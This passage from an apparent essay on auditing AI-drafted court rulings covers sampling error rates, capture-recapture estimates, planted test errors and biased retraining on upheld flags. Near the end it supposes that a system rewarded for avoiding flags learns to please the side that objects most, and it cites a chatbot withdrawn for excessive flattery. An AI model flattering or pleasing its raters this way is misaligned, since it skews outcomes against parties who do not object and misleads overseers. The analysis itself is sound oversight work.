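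Suppose a checker examines 300 such passages against the record and finds no errors. If 1% of all unflagged passages were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely. The court can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* passages contains no errors, the upper limit is 3/*n*. If the checker instead found nine errors, the best estimate would be 3%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%.

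The 300 passages must be independent. Fifty from each of six rulings would not be, because one misread contract could cause errors in many passages of the same ruling. Taking one passage from each of 300 rulings is much better, and checking them takes 20 hours at an assumed four minutes each. The 5% check in the workload example covers fewer than four whole rulings per 100 drafts, so the court would need about 8,000 drafts to sample 300 rulings that way.

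The checker can also miss errors. If the checker catches only 82% of them, as the legal expert did in Recchia and colleagues' test, finding no errors in a sample of 300 unflagged passages puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%. Even 1% may be too high. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 40% of rulings with 50 unflagged passages would contain at least one error.

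An overall rate can also hide a large difference between groups, as in the earlier example of employers and workers. A court should take a separate sample of passages that go against people without lawyers, even though it has to check another 300 passages to get an equally tight limit for that group.

*From Process to Evidence* objects that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgement about one doesn't generalise. This is right about a single award, since a sample can't show whether the subcontractor's own draft is correct. But a court that uses one system on thousands of discovery motions can sample the drafts to estimate how often they are wrong. A second objection, that reviewing a document can't reveal what it omits, is harder to answer. For at least some of the sample, the checker has to start from the parties'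 filings and work out what the ruling should have addressed, which takes much longer than four minutes.

A sample of 300 is as informative about 100,000 drafts as about 10,000, so this kind of oversight takes less work per draft as volume grows. Caputo makes the same point about audits of government AI systems, whose results agencies can often reuse across many decisions. But the results no longer apply when the system changes. Caputo proposes a rule specifying which model updates require a new legal process, and a court could use a similar rule to decide when to draw a new sample.

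### Estimating errors from two inspectors

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. In the early 1990s, software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program after several people have inspected it. If the estimate is high, the team inspects the work again before building on it.

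Suppose two inspectors separately read the same set of drafts. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second inspector therefore found 60% of the errors the first had found. If the second inspector also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together the inspectors found 46 different errors, so they both missed about four.

The general formula for the estimated total number of errors is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each inspector found and *m* is the number both found. It assumes that an error found by one inspector is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This assumption tends to fail because both inspectors find the easy errors. In an extreme case, a set of drafts has 20 invented citations that both inspectors find and 30 errors of reasoning that neither finds. The formula gives a total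 of 20, so the inspectors would appear to have found everything. Two AI checkers built on the same model could easily produce this result.

Opposing parties cause the opposite problem because they look for different errors. Suppose 50 errors hurt contractors and 50 hurt subcontractors. The contractors flag 40 of the errors that hurt them and, by accident, one that helps them. The subcontractors flag 20 that hurt them and, also by accident, one that helps them. If the other side also flagged each of these accidental finds, the overlap is two. The formula then gives 41 × 21 / 2, or about 430 errors, when the true number is 100. With no overlap, it gives no finite answer.

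The method works better if the court compares a party's flags with a neutral checker's findings and counts only errors that hurt that party. For example, suppose a checker who hasn't seen the flags finds 30 errors that hurt workers in a set of drafts. The workers flagged ten real errors in the same drafts, including six of those 30. Their estimated catch rate is therefore 20%, and the estimated total number of errors that hurt them is 50. The method will still overstate the catch rate if both the checker and the workers mostly find easy errors, so the court should calculate the rate separately for facts, citations and reasoning.

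### Planted errors

A third method is to plant errors and count how many the parties flag. If a court plants 20 and the parties catch 12, their catch rate for errors of that kind is 60%. The court knows where the errors are, so this method, unlike the others, doesn't depend on a checker who can find them. OpenAI's researchers used planted bugs to test CriticGPT, and the Princeton team planted false citations in old appeal briefs.

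The catch rate for planted errors is a reliable guide to the catch rate for real ones only if the two kinds of error are similar. A planted date that contradicts an exhibit is easier to catch than a plausible misreading of a precedent. The court must also plant errors against both sides, or it will learn only how well one side catches them.

Planting errors in live cases is much harder to defend. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners, but the screener is an employee and the passenger loses nothing. A dismissed worker who receives a planted finding of misconduct may accept a poor settlement, or give up, before the court corrects it. She might also pay a lawyer to refute something the court knew was false. Warning everyone that some drafts contain planted errors would be more honest, but it would make parties search harder than usual and give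 them reason to doubt everything the court sends them. A planted error the court forgot to remove could also end up in a final judgment.

Testing on closed cases avoids these problems. A court could pay the original lawyers, and the parties who had no lawyer, to read a new draft of the decision after telling them that it may contain planted errors. They might read less carefully than in a live case because they would have less at stake. Reviewers could agree to a similar test with a mixture of correct and mistaken flags. This would measure how often they uphold the correct ones, which random checks of unflagged passages can't do.

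### Using upheld flags to improve the system

An upheld flag can help people who never object. If one tenant's lawyer shows that the system misreads a notice requirement, the court can correct the instruction or source that caused the mistake and search other pending drafts for the same mistake. This partly answers Kralik's complaint that an AI system spreads one misreading through a whole court, since one capable party can trigger a correction for everyone. Flagging an error that concerns only one case, such as a misdated email, doesn't help people in other cases.

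Retraining the system on upheld flags is less even-handed. In the earlier example, 1,000 passages contain 50 errors that hurt employers and 50 that hurt workers. The employers flag 45 of theirs and the workers flag ten, so 82% of the available training examples are errors that hurt employers. If we generously assume that retraining prevents exactly the errors that the parties flagged, the next 1,000 passages will contain five errors that hurt employers and 40 that hurt workers.

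If both sides catch the same shares of errors as before, the final rulings contain on average half an error that hurts employers, down from five before retraining, and 32 that hurt workers, down from 40. Errors have fallen by 90% for employers and by 20% for workers. The system started out making equal numbers of mistakes against each side in its drafts, but now makes eight times as many against workers as against employers.

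If the developer treats every unflagged passage as correct, the system will be trained on the 40 errors that workers missed as examples of how to write a ruling. If the developer rewards the system for avoiding flags, it may learn to please the side that flags most. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Chatbot users are not litigants, but the case shows how a system can learn to please the people who give feedback.

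The decisions people object to can be a poor sample of all decisions. In Michigan, the fraud findings that people appealed were wrong more often than the rest, so a developer who had only the appeals would have overestimated the error rate and had no examples from the great majority of cases. In Los Angeles debt cases, where few defendants respond, nearly all the flags would come from creditors.

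A developer could correct for uneven flagging by giving more weight to flags from people who rarely object. Suppose 50 errors hurt workers and 50 hurt employers. If workers flag 20% of theirs, each of their ten flags would count five times. If employers flag 90%, each of their 45 flags would count about 1.1 times, and the two sides' flags would carry equal total weight. But the ten errors that workers caught may be mostly wrong dates and missing documents, and weighting can't supply examples of the legal errors that none of them noticed.

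Errors found in random checks are better training material because they don't depend on who complained, though there will be fewer of them. The court must not use the same passages to train and test the system, or the system will look better than it is. The court also needs a new random check after each round of training, with separate results for each side. Schwartz wants courts to evaluate AI tools continuously for accuracy, workload and disparate impacts. The number of flags can't serve as that evaluation because it would fall if the drafts improved for everyone, but also if the remaining errors mostly hurt people who don't object.
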